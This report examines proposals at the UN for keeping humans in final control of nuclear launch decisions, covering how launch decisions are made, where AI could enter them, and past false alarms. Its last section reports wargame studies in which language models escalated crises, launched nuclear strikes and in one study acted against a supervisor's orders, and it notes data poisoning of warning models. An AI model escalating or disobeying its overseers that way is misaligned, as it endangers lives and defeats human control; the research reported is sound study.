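# Proposals at the United Nations for human control of nuclear launch decisions and a Security Council working group on AI

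## The 2023 proposals and the UN bodies they concern

On 18 July 2023 the United Nations Security Council, which is responsible for international peace and security, held its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence (AI). Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences who directs a research centre on AI ethics and governance, told the meeting that humans should always keep the final decision on the use of nuclear weapons, whatever AI does elsewhere in the system. This report calls that rule human final authority. Zeng also suggested that the Council consider setting up a working group on AI. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, took up the nuclear question in its resolution 80/23 of 2025. There is no sign that the Council has set up the working group.

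### The meeting of 18 July 2023

The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members, and the United Kingdom held it in July 2023. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview by an independent group that follows the Council's work, described the meeting as one of the presidency's signature events and part of a wider British campaign. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced in June that Britain would host the first major summit on AI safety that autumn. Council members had touched on AI before, for instance at an informal meeting on emerging technologies that China organised with Kenya and Mexico in 2021, but they had never held a formal meeting devoted to it.

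Barbara Woodward, the British ambassador to the UN, circulated the reasons beforehand in *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (Woodward, 2023). She argued that the Council has primary responsibility for peace and so has a role in considering how new technologies affect its work. Her concept note listed possible benefits of AI, such as early warning of conflicts and real-time monitoring of ceasefires, and risks, including cyberattacks, disinformation and the use of AI to design weapons of mass destruction. Two of the three people who briefed the Council raised the question of who decides on a nuclear launch, which was not in the note.

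António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke first. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, asked states to agree that nuclear weapons must stay under human control, and that this control "should never be withdrawn". Zeng was therefore not the only speaker that morning to propose the nuclear rule. Guterres also welcomed calls for a new UN entity on AI, inspired by models such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would be a far larger undertaking than a working group of the Council. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke next and did not mention nuclear weapons. He was concerned that private companies dominate the development of AI while governments lack reliable ways to test what the companies build.

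Zeng spoke third and introduced his remarks as his "personal view", according to the official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). The Council's president had invited him and Clark under rule 39 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure, which allows the Council to hear people who can inform it. Such guests have no vote. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, thanked Zeng and said that the Council could study the use of AI in conflicts, but mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor a working group. None of the Council's five permanent members mentioned nuclear weapons by name in its statement, although all five have them. Brazil and Ecuador did, and both expressed alarm at a possible link to AI. No delegation responded to the working-group idea, and Russia doubted that the Council should discuss AI at all.

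### What Zeng proposed

Zeng published his own version of the speech as *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023). Its wording differs slightly from that of the official record, but the two are nearly identical on nuclear weapons. In both, Zeng says that humans should "always maintain and be responsible for" the final decision to use them. He presents this as his opinion ("In my view" in the record, "In my own view" in the published text) and does not say which body should adopt it or in what form.

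He was even more tentative about the working group. In both versions, he suggested that the Council "consider the possibility" of a group on AI for peace and security, rather than asking it to create one. The group would work on near-term and long-term challenges.

The texts also differ in small ways that don't affect either proposal. The record describes human control of weapons as "adequate, effective and responsible", while Zeng's text has "sufficient" instead of "adequate". The record refers to "near-term" challenges, and Zeng's text to "short-term" ones. The UN press summary of the meeting uses "sufficient", as in Zeng's text, but "near-term", as in the record, so probably neither version is an exact transcript of what he said.

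The proposals are independent of each other. A nuclear-armed government could promise to keep final authority with humans without any working group, and the Council could set up a working group that dealt only with disinformation and cyberattacks. Only the Council can create its own working group, while the nuclear rule is up to the governments that have the weapons, several of which have no permanent seat on the Council.

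### His reasons

Zeng said that current AI systems, including generative AI, process information and seem intelligent but have no real understanding, so people cannot trust them as responsible agents in human decisions. He concluded that AI should not directly make life-and-death decisions and that governments should not use it to automate diplomacy. In the UN Security Council record, but not in his published text, he supports the point about diplomacy by saying that AI might exploit and amplify human failings such as deception and distrust. He thought people may use generative AI for assistance but should never let it replace their own decision-making.

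Zeng wanted human control of all AI-enabled weapons to be sufficient, effective and responsible, and he gave cognitive overload as an example of what to avoid. An operator who receives more information from a machine than they can take in may still press the button, but it's doubtful that they control much. The same problem could arise under his nuclear rule, which requires a human to make the final decision but leaves open what AI may do before then, such as detecting an attack or drawing up the options. A president with a few minutes to act on an AI system's warning would still make the final decision, as the rule requires. Zeng did not address whether that would count as effective control.

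Zeng then said that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. In the near term, he said, nobody has found a way to protect people from AI that exploits human weaknesses, and such an AI would not even know what human life and death are. The long-term danger is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Zeng said humans have not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and finding one may take decades.

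Zeng proposed that the working group address these two dangers. He argued that work at the expert level would be more flexible and more scientific, that consensus would be easier to reach from a scientific and technical point of view, and that the group could then help Council members with their decisions. He was presumably comparing this with the political level, at which the Council's ambassadors negotiate, though he did not say so. At the UN, "expert" often means a mid-ranking diplomat who handles a particular file, but Zeng's appeal to science suggests that he had researchers in mind. He did not say who would appoint them, how long the group would last or what it would produce.

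Zeng gave no separate argument for human control of nuclear launch decisions. After discussing the working group, he recalled a boy who had once asked him whether an AI-assisted nuclear bomb could save the Earth from an asteroid. He thought the idea scientifically doubtful and very risky, but better than using AI to help people attack one another with nuclear weapons. He then stated the nuclear proposal. Readers have to infer the reason for it, and the natural one is that a machine with no understanding of life and death cannot be responsible for a decision that could end millions of lives.

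That argument is reasonable, but it depends on a claim about current systems, while the rule is meant to apply "always". If someone built an AI with real understanding, the argument would no longer apply to it. The justification for the rule would then be either the worry about superintelligence or the idea that someone must be accountable for the decision. The phrase "be responsible for" suggests the second.

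### The nuclear-armed states and the bodies that could act

Nine states have or are believed to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Israel does not publicly acknowledge its arsenal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that the nine held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Almost 86 per cent of these belonged to Russia and the United States, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). Human final authority over nuclear launches is a rule for these nine governments, so the main question about any UN body or treaty is how many of them it can bind.

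**The Security Council** has 15 members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, the UN's founding treaty, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. No other UN body has comparable power over governments on matters of peace and security. The Council also makes recommendations and issues statements, which are not binding. A decision on a matter of substance needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. The Council could therefore in principle impose human final authority on all nine nuclear-armed states, but only if no permanent member vetoed the rule.

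**The General Assembly** consists of all 193 UN members, including the nine nuclear-armed states. Each member has one vote, and there is no veto. Its resolutions are recommendations, except on internal matters such as the UN budget, so resolution 80/23 does not oblige any government to keep a human in charge. Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to **the First Committee**, where the same 193 members debate and vote on them before the full Assembly votes again.

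A General Assembly recommendation can still lead to a binding treaty. *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes one case. On 27 October 2016 the First Committee adopted a draft resolution to open negotiations on a ban on nuclear weapons. The full Assembly approved it on 23 December, and talks opened in New York the following March. The resulting treaty binds only the states that join it.

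Two treaties matter for the nuclear proposal. The older is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Geo.tv's *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists its aims as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, promoting complete disarmament and encouraging cooperation on peaceful nuclear energy. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which are also the Council's five permanent members, and obliges them to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. The other parties agree never to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and the parties have never formally settled its status.

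The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds its parties, but it contains no rule on who may order a launch. The parties could agree on one at their review conferences, which normally take place every five years. A conference's final document carries political weight but is not a new treaty. The document requires consensus, so any party can block it. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the 191 parties could not agree even on a watered-down text in May 2026, the third such failure in a row.

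The newer treaty, the **Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW)**, came out of the 2016 vote. States adopted it in 2017, and it entered into force in January 2021. It bans the development, testing, production, possession, use and threat of use of nuclear weapons, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). The treaty text, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), places its duties on each "State Party". WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that the treaty had 75 States Parties by December 2026 and that another 26 states had signed without ratifying. None of the nine nuclear-armed states is among them, and all nine boycotted the treaty's first review conference that month. The states that have joined have given up nuclear weapons, so they have no launch decision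 to reserve for a human. They can call on the nine to keep humans in control, as they did at that conference, but the treaty gives them no way to require it.

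## How a nuclear launch decision is made and where AI could enter it

Yi Zeng's rule covers one step in a longer process. Before a leader decides whether to launch, sensors detect a possible attack, officers judge whether it is real, and advisers explain the leader's options. If the leader orders a launch, the order must then reach the crews who launch the weapons. The sensors, people, procedures and communication links involved in these steps are called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

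The United States is the main example here because it publishes the most about its system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate that this system is made up of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Pentagon is replacing many of them, and the Congressional Budget Office expects upkeep and modernisation to cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) argues that the replacement makes it more urgent to decide how to use AI.

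Automation in this field long predates the current wave of AI. American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track launches, though human operators still interpret the results. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, therefore reserve the word "AI" for systems that learn from large datasets rather than follow rules a programmer wrote. The difference matters for safety because engineers can read a written rule and work out how it will treat a given signal, but they mostly have to test a trained model on examples and hope that the examples resemble real signals.

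### How much time there is

A long-range missile from Russia would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine close to the American coast might take half as long, according to a primer on launch authority by the Congressional Research Service. If the President wants to fire back before the warheads land, detection, assessment, discussion, decision and launch all have to fit into that time. Some analysts estimate that the President would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide.

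The primer does not divide the remaining minutes among the other steps or specify whether the 10-minute estimate is for land-based or submarine-launched missiles. The estimate is unlikely to be right for both, because if the President took nine minutes, everyone else would have about 21 minutes with a land-based missile but only about six with a submarine-launched one. For a submarine-launched missile, either the officers would have to work more than three times as fast or the President would have less time.

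This time pressure comes only from the option to launch before the enemy's warheads arrive. The President could wait instead, because submarines at sea might survive an attack on American territory and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis. The President could also use nuclear weapons first, with no missile on the way and no fixed deadline, since the United States has never adopted a no-first-use policy. In those cases, people might have hours or days to check an AI system's output.

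The option to launch promptly is still central to American planning. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts want to give it up because haste could start a nuclear war by accident. Its defenders reply that a President can always choose to delay, and that advisers are unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. The military shows no sign of wanting to give it up. Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll opposed lowering the alert level of land-based missiles in written answers to the Senate in October 2025 (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*). He was then the nominee to lead US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of American nuclear forces, and has since become its commander.

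Rivals that are close to each other, such as India and Pakistan, have less time than this. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, argues in the journal *Survival* that hypersonic missiles and better ways of evading radar could shrink the window to as little as three minutes, according to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian news report on his article. That is a worst case, not an estimate for every pair of rivals, but a leader with so little time could probably only accept or reject what the screen shows.

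### Detection

The current US infrared warning satellites, which the Air Force began deploying in 2011, detect missile launches around the world. The Space Force, a separate military branch that Congress created in 2019, now operates them and is developing their successors. It also runs large radars that detect and track missiles heading for North America.

An obvious use of AI at this stage is to distinguish missiles from other objects. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Software could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or check for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. Agahi considers this last use especially valuable because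 technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms.

At this stage, the software could mistake a harmless object for a missile and set off an urgent decision that nobody needed to make. It could also discard a real missile as clutter, leaving the leader with less warning time. The harder engineers try to suppress false tracks, the more likely the software is to discard a real one.

It is also difficult to predict how often either error would happen. NC3 offers little training data and few benchmarks, as Mennesson and Harjani point out, so a system that does well in simulations may struggle in actual operations. Engineers can record test flights and satellite launches, but they have no recording of a large nuclear attack because there has never been one. An attacker would also presumably try to make a real attack look different from the tests.

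Some uses of AI come before a missile is launched. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, which draws on government documents, contracting records and statements by commanders, describes AI tools that help predict when an adversary is about to launch a nuclear weapon and find equipment that could be disabled to stop it. The military calls this "left of launch", a term the magazine traces to a 2014 memo on missile defence by the heads of the Army and the Navy, its first known public use. The article warns that such tools will lead to pre-emptive strikes on nuclear forces. This is a forecast, and the campaigns it uses as examples, in Iran and Venezuela, were not attacks on a nuclear-armed state.

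The worry is still serious because a false missile track is usually exposed when no warhead arrives, but nothing comparable exposes a false prediction of a launch, particularly after an attack on the supposed launcher. Requiring human final authority over nuclear launches would not cover such an attack if it used conventional or cyber weapons, even though the state under attack might respond with nuclear ones.

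### Assessment

Officers then have to decide whether an attack is really happening. The American system for this, Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, combines data from satellites and ground sensors, including some that detect nuclear explosions. The Congressional Research Service says the system uses "dual phenomenology", which means two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar.

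An example with invented numbers shows why the second source matters. Suppose that one in a million suspicious signals comes from a real attack, and that each type of sensor confirms 99 per cent of real attacks but also wrongly confirms one in a thousand harmless signals. If the infrared satellites confirm an attack, the chance that it is real is only about 0.1 per cent, because false confirmations outnumber true ones by roughly a thousand to one. If the radars also confirm it, and their errors are independent of the satellites' errors, the chance rises to about 50 per cent.

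AI could undo this gain without anyone noticing. If a single model interprets both the infrared and the radar data, or if engineers train two models on the same faulty examples, both reports can be wrong for the same reason. If the two always fail together, the second confirmation adds nothing, and the chance of a real attack stays at 0.1 per cent. The President would still hear that two different kinds of sensor agree.

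The Pentagon wants to combine more data. Agahi reports that its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, has announced plans for a tool that would merge information from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources and find connections that human analysts might miss. Correll told the Senate that adding "non-traditional" sensors to the warning system would make threat warnings more accurate, though he did not say in that answer that AI would process their data. More sources help if they stay independent. It may be harder to determine who is responsible for keeping them independent, because US Space Command now runs the sensors and the computer system that fuses their data, while STRATCOM answers for the integrity of the whole system.

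A correct report of a launch does not prove that the country is under attack, because it could be a missile test, a satellite launch or a strike on somebody else. Agahi argues that telling these apart requires an understanding of the political and military context that AI systems may lack. An officer who knows that a neighbouring country announced a test last week can discount a signal that a model trained only on sensor data would flag as alarming.

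An adversary could also interfere with the assessment through "data poisoning", which means tampering with the examples from which a model learns, for instance so that it ignores a particular type of missile. Mennesson and Harjani warn that such manipulation could go unnoticed until a crisis. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that many experts, including former military officials, fear that false or corrupted data could lead to hasty or misguided launch decisions. Neither article describes a case in which this has happened. It is difficult for an attacker to reach data on closed military networks, but the secrecy of those networks also means that fewer people are in a position to find the damage.

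### The conference and the options

If the warning looks serious, the President joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the highest-ranking American officer) and other military leaders. They describe and assess the possible attack and explain the options. A military aide who is always near the President carries a case, the "football", which reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. The President can choose one of these or, if there is time, ask STRATCOM to prepare another.

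AI could write the summary the President hears, forecast how an adversary would respond to each option, rank the options, or draw up new ones faster than a staff could. An error in this work would be harder to spot than a false radar track, because no second sensor can check a recommendation. The model might overrate the chance that a limited strike stays limited, or omit the option of waiting because nobody asked for it.

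American commanders have described AI's role only in general terms. The Congressional Research Service reports that General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor at STRATCOM, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human "in the loop". Salem reports in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* that Correll, as commander, told STRATCOM's annual Deterrence Symposium that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems. He listed these as separate efforts, so the remark does not show that AI is going into NC3, let alone into the President's options.

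In a 2026 interview, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the analysts Scharre and Depp said the Pentagon was moving slowly on AI in nuclear operations, which was "clearly taking a back seat" to AI in planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. They named NC3 cybersecurity as one area in which work continues. They also noted that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. The slow pace in nuclear operations is therefore only limited reassurance, because officers who get used to such tools in conventional war may expect to have them in a nuclear crisis.

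There is less to go on for other countries. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, a think tank, of how American, Chinese and Russian sources discuss AI in NC3. All three mention early warning, command and targeting:

| Function | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Better warning and attack assessment | Better strategic early warning | Faster threat detection and damage prediction |
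| Command and control | Decision support, integrated planning and a more resilient NC3 | Command and decision-making as a major area for AI in defence | Decision support already in daily use, and possible help with planning retaliation |
| Targeting | Better targeting | Better targeting and missile guidance | Target recognition by radar, which older algorithms do poorly |

The table records what people in the three countries write and say, which may differ from what their forces have installed. The Russian entry on decision support comes closest to claiming current use, but it concerns day-to-day activities and the management of combat operations and doesn't mention AI advising on nuclear launches. Chinese strategists have also warned against relying on AI too much. The Observer Research Foundation sees little sign that India will automate its NC3 in the short to medium term, because political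 leaders keep close control of the weapons.

### Authentication, transmission and execution

In the United States, only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this "sole authority" to NSC-30, a 1948 policy paper that left the decision to the President. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, a former Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

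To give the order, the President proves his identity to Pentagon officials with codes that he reportedly carries on a card called the "biscuit". The order then goes to the Pentagon and to STRATCOM, which prepares the weapons for the chosen option. Hardened satellites carry messages between commanders and forces, and Navy E-6B aircraft can relay orders to submarines. If an attack destroys the command centres on the ground, the President can use a converted Boeing 747 instead.

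The most likely use of AI here is protecting the network from intruders, which Scharre and Depp mention. Such software looks for unusual traffic, and a nuclear launch order is extremely unusual, so the software could block a genuine order, which might leave the United States unable to retaliate. It could also miss an intruder and let a false message get further through the network. AI also makes it easier to imitate a voice, which could confuse an emergency conference, though an impostor would still need the President's codes to authenticate an order.

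AI has the least to offer at the execution stage, and a failure there would be the most direct because a mistaken launch could happen without anyone deciding to launch. In its defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise the validation of messages from command authorities, or the principle that carrying out the President's decision requires "positive human actions". The Congressional Research Service describes this as a statement of policy.

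### Russia's Perimeter system

Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, is the closest known thing to automated retaliation. The Soviet Union built it late in the Cold War so that its forces could strike back even if an American attack killed the leadership in Moscow. RTVI quotes Orlando as saying that the idea appeals because retaliatory strikes would go ahead even if any part of the command system stopped working, and an attacker who knows this has less reason to attack. He writes that some experts now advocate a Dead Hand that runs on AI.

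The existence of Russia's Perimeter system is well established. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that it was in operation. He said special rockets could relay the launch command when no other link to the missile launchers worked.

Much of what outsiders believe about how Perimeter works comes from former Soviet officers, above all Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on it. According to Yarynich, the leadership switches the system on during a crisis. Sensors then monitor for signs of nuclear explosions on home territory, and the system checks whether it can still reach the General Staff. If there have been explosions and communication with the General Staff is lost, authority to launch passes to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew can fire command rockets, which broadcast launch orders in flight to the surviving missiles.

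Yarynich said that Soviet planners considered and rejected a machine that would launch with no human involved, though some popular accounts describe one. No good public evidence shows that Russia has since removed the crew or added AI, but outsiders can't rule it out. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast with two former US officials, is advertised as discussing why Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States doesn't. The difference presumably depends on how confident each country is that its leaders and forces would survive a first strike.

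If Yarynich's description is right, Perimeter arguably satisfies Zeng's rule, because people in a bunker make the final decision. But they would make it only after a machine had indicated that the country was under nuclear attack and its leaders were out of reach. They would have little way to check this themselves, and their post's sole purpose would be to fire.

### A human decision in name only

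The bunker crew is an extreme case, but an American President could also be left to say yes or no to a decision mostly made elsewhere, without anyone breaking a rule. A machine may have selected the information the President sees, so that a doubtful reading from one radar never reaches the conference. There may be too little time to question that information. Or the machine may have ranked the options, so that the President approves the first one because there is no time to work through the others.

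Presidents have always depended on information that other people select, plans that other people write and a timetable set by missile flight times. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, has described the existing system as "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debate. AI could change how a President tests the advice he receives. He can now ask a general how sure he is, watch him hesitate, and turn to a colleague who disagrees. If everyone in the conference is reading from the same AI-generated assessment, he may not find anyone who disagrees.

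AI could also change how readily people accept advice, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Mennesson and Harjani expect this bias in NC3 because a model's recommendations can look more objective than a person's, and because operators under pressure have little time to check them. Their reasoning is plausible, but they didn't measure the effect.

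In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested the tendency to over-rely on automation in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and some received a suggestion from either an AI system or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance appeared among people who knew a little, and it levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own judgement also affected the results.

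The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result is weak evidence of how often a trained warning officer would defer to a machine. It does count against the view that people always trust computers too much. It also suggests that a short introduction to AI could make things worse, by teaching people enough to trust a system but not enough to doubt it. Most heads of government probably know a little about AI, so if the pattern holds for them, they are close to the level of knowledge at which people are most likely to trust it too much. However, the stakes may make them more cautious than someone sorting pictures of aircraft, and officers have sometimes refused to believe their instruments in past false alarms.

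In the conventional war against Iran in 2026, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which made targeting much faster. On 28 February, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi cites it as an example of what can happen when nobody adequately checks the intelligence behind an assessment. Faulty intelligence can lead to a strike on the wrong building without AI, so the case doesn't show that AI caused the deaths. It is relevant to nuclear launch decisions because people were in charge of that campaign too, and they had more time than a President would have with a missile on the way.

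### Conditions for a real human decision

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human launch authority will be meaningful only if security agreements turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. The failures at each step suggest that these safeguards would have to give the people involved enough time, independent information, an understanding of the system's limits, and the freedom to refuse.

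AI could give leaders more or less time to decide. If faster analysis cuts three minutes from the assessment of an attack, the President could use those minutes to ask questions, or the military could plan to launch earlier. Mennesson and Harjani fear that rapid output will shorten the time for deliberation and diplomacy. Competition between rivals makes that the more likely result unless governments decide otherwise. The surest way to gain time is to have submarines and command links that can survive an attack, which has little to do with AI. A state that has them does not have to launch before the warheads land, so its leader can wait for better information.

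For the information to be independent, at least one route from a sensor to the leader must bypass the model used by the others. Two sensors are not enough if the same software processes both. Separate teams would have to build and train the software for each route, and the officers in the conference would need the original readings as well as the summary. A military could test the routes' independence in exercises by feeding a false attack into one and checking whether the other still shows no attack.

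The people who use the system also have to know where it is likely to go wrong. Its average accuracy is of little help in a nuclear crisis, because conditions would be unusual. An officer would help the President more by saying that the model has never dealt with this type of missile, or that it performs badly when one satellite is out of action. Horowitz and Kahn's result suggests that this takes thorough training, which should include exercises in which the machine gives a wrong answer with high confidence, so that officers get some practice overruling it.

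The freedom to refuse is the hardest condition to write into a procedure. For the President, it means that doing nothing is always an option and that no system proceeds by default if the President does not answer in time. The officers who receive the order have less freedom, because they must follow legal orders from a competent authority. The Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultations, and perhaps a changed order, than to a refusal. Consultations take time, and so does a legal objection to a target proposed by an AI system, because someone must first find out why the system proposed it.

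## Arguments for and against reserving the launch decision to humans

Giving a leader enough time and independent information to make a real decision is expensive, so governments need a good reason to require it. Supporters of human final authority make four main arguments: machines make mistakes in situations that were missing from their training data, automated responses on both sides could escalate a crisis faster than leaders can intervene, someone must be answerable for a nuclear launch, and a launch can't be reversed. Opponents argue that people are slow and also make mistakes, and that leaders killed in an attack can't order retaliation. A separate concern is that the rule distracts from nuclear disarmament.

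### Rare events and false alarms

*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) quotes Michael Horowitz as saying that early-warning software would depend entirely on simulated data because it would have no real nuclear attacks to learn from. A simulation contains only what its designers thought of, and the Cold War's false alarms had causes that nobody had planned for.

On 9 November 1979, data for a simulated attack got into the live warning system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks. NORAD's computers showed a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the President's airborne command post, without the President on board. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing.

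On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines and, seconds later, many more. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers doubted the warning because the numbers kept changing for no apparent reason, the displays at other command posts did not match, and the sensors showed no launches. A failed computer chip in the communications equipment was inserting digits into messages that should have reported zero missiles. The same thing happened three days later.

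On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, decided that the warning was an error and reported it as a false alarm. In later interviews, he said that he had expected a real American attack to involve many more missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also said he had been far from certain. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

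These cases are weaker evidence for human judgement than they appear. In 1979 and 1980, officers found the errors by comparing the displays with the sensors, which software can also do. Petrov's reasoning is harder to automate because it depended on what an American attack would plausibly look like. A programmer could have told the system to ignore an attack with only five missiles, but an attacker could then have exploited that rule by launching five.

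Three correct calls are also weak evidence of how often people would get it wrong. If officers wrongly believed one false alarm in three, they would still get all three right about 30 per cent of the time. The better argument for human control is that the people involved could look for an explanation outside the system, such as an exercise, a broken chip or a flaw in a new satellite. A system that launches on its own can check only for the faults its designers anticipated.

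### How much to trust an alarm

In the earlier example, which used invented numbers for individual signals, nearly all alarms from a single sensor were false. Counting by days also shows how often a false alarm would occur.

Suppose that on any given day there is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a real attack and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, and that the sensor detects 99.9 per cent of real attacks. These are assumptions, not estimates for any actual system. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then:

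(0.999 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.01, or 1 per cent.

In other words, a million days would bring about one real attack and 100 false alarms.

If a second sensor has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first one's, it will confirm only one in 10,000 of those false alarms but almost every real attack. A double alarm is then genuine about 99 per cent of the time. But if the second sensor repeats the first one's false alarm in 10 per cent of cases, perhaps because the same software interprets both, it will confirm ten false alarms for every real attack. A double alarm is then genuine only about 9 per cent of the time.

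| Source of the alarm | Chance that it is genuine | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | About 1% | 27 years |
| Two independent sensors | About 99% | 270,000 years |
| Two sensors, with 10% of false alarms repeated | About 9% | 270 years |

If a government connected its missiles to the system in the last row, it would launch by mistake about ten times for every real attack. Even if both sensors detected every attack, only 9 per cent of double alarms would be genuine, because nearly all the errors come from false alarms that the sensors share.

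The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If the chance rises to 1 in 1,000 per day during a severe crisis, an alarm from one sensor is genuine about 91 per cent of the time. Software can do this arithmetic, but it can't get the 1 in 1,000 from past nuclear missile attacks, because there have been none. Somebody has to judge the political situation, which is a reason to involve people but not to trust them blindly. A frightened leader who overestimates the chance of an attack will also trust the alarm too much.

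### Escalation faster than leaders can intervene

One country's system might raise the alert level because a rival has begun an exercise. The rival's system could classify this as preparation for an attack and disperse its missiles, which the first system could then classify as a sign that an attack is imminent. Both systems may be working exactly as designed, but together they would bring the two countries close to a war that neither government wants.

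NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, printed a fictional scenario in which Chinese leaders authorise a strike planned by an AI system at 5:20 in the morning. Seven seconds later, an American system warns that missiles will hit the Philippines in 73 seconds and recommends a limited nuclear strike. By 6:24, millions are dead. In the peace talks, the Chinese side claims that its systems were only responding to Vietnamese manoeuvres.

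The scenario is an illustration, not evidence. In it, human leaders approve the Chinese strike because they believe an American attack could begin at any moment, so the rule might not be enough.

The argument about runaway speed depends on both sides automating their responses, because the exchange slows down if one side waits for a person. Nuclear missiles also take minutes to arrive, however quickly a computer orders the launch. The danger is therefore greatest in cyber operations and conventional strikes. Human final authority over nuclear weapons does not cover these, but it would stop such an exchange from turning nuclear automatically.

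### Language models in simulated crises

No one has observed two automated command systems confront each other in a real crisis, so researchers have had language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders in war games.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study of this kind. Each game had eight fictional countries, all controlled by the same model, and lasted 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions, from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten games for each combination.

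All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the games. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up at most 0.21 per cent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and about 7 per cent for GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training. GPT-4-Base's written justification for one attack contained the words "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now several generations old. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders.

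Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reported far more nuclear use. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely inspired by the early Cold War, over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose an action from a ladder of 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement, and neither side could see the other's choice until both had chosen.

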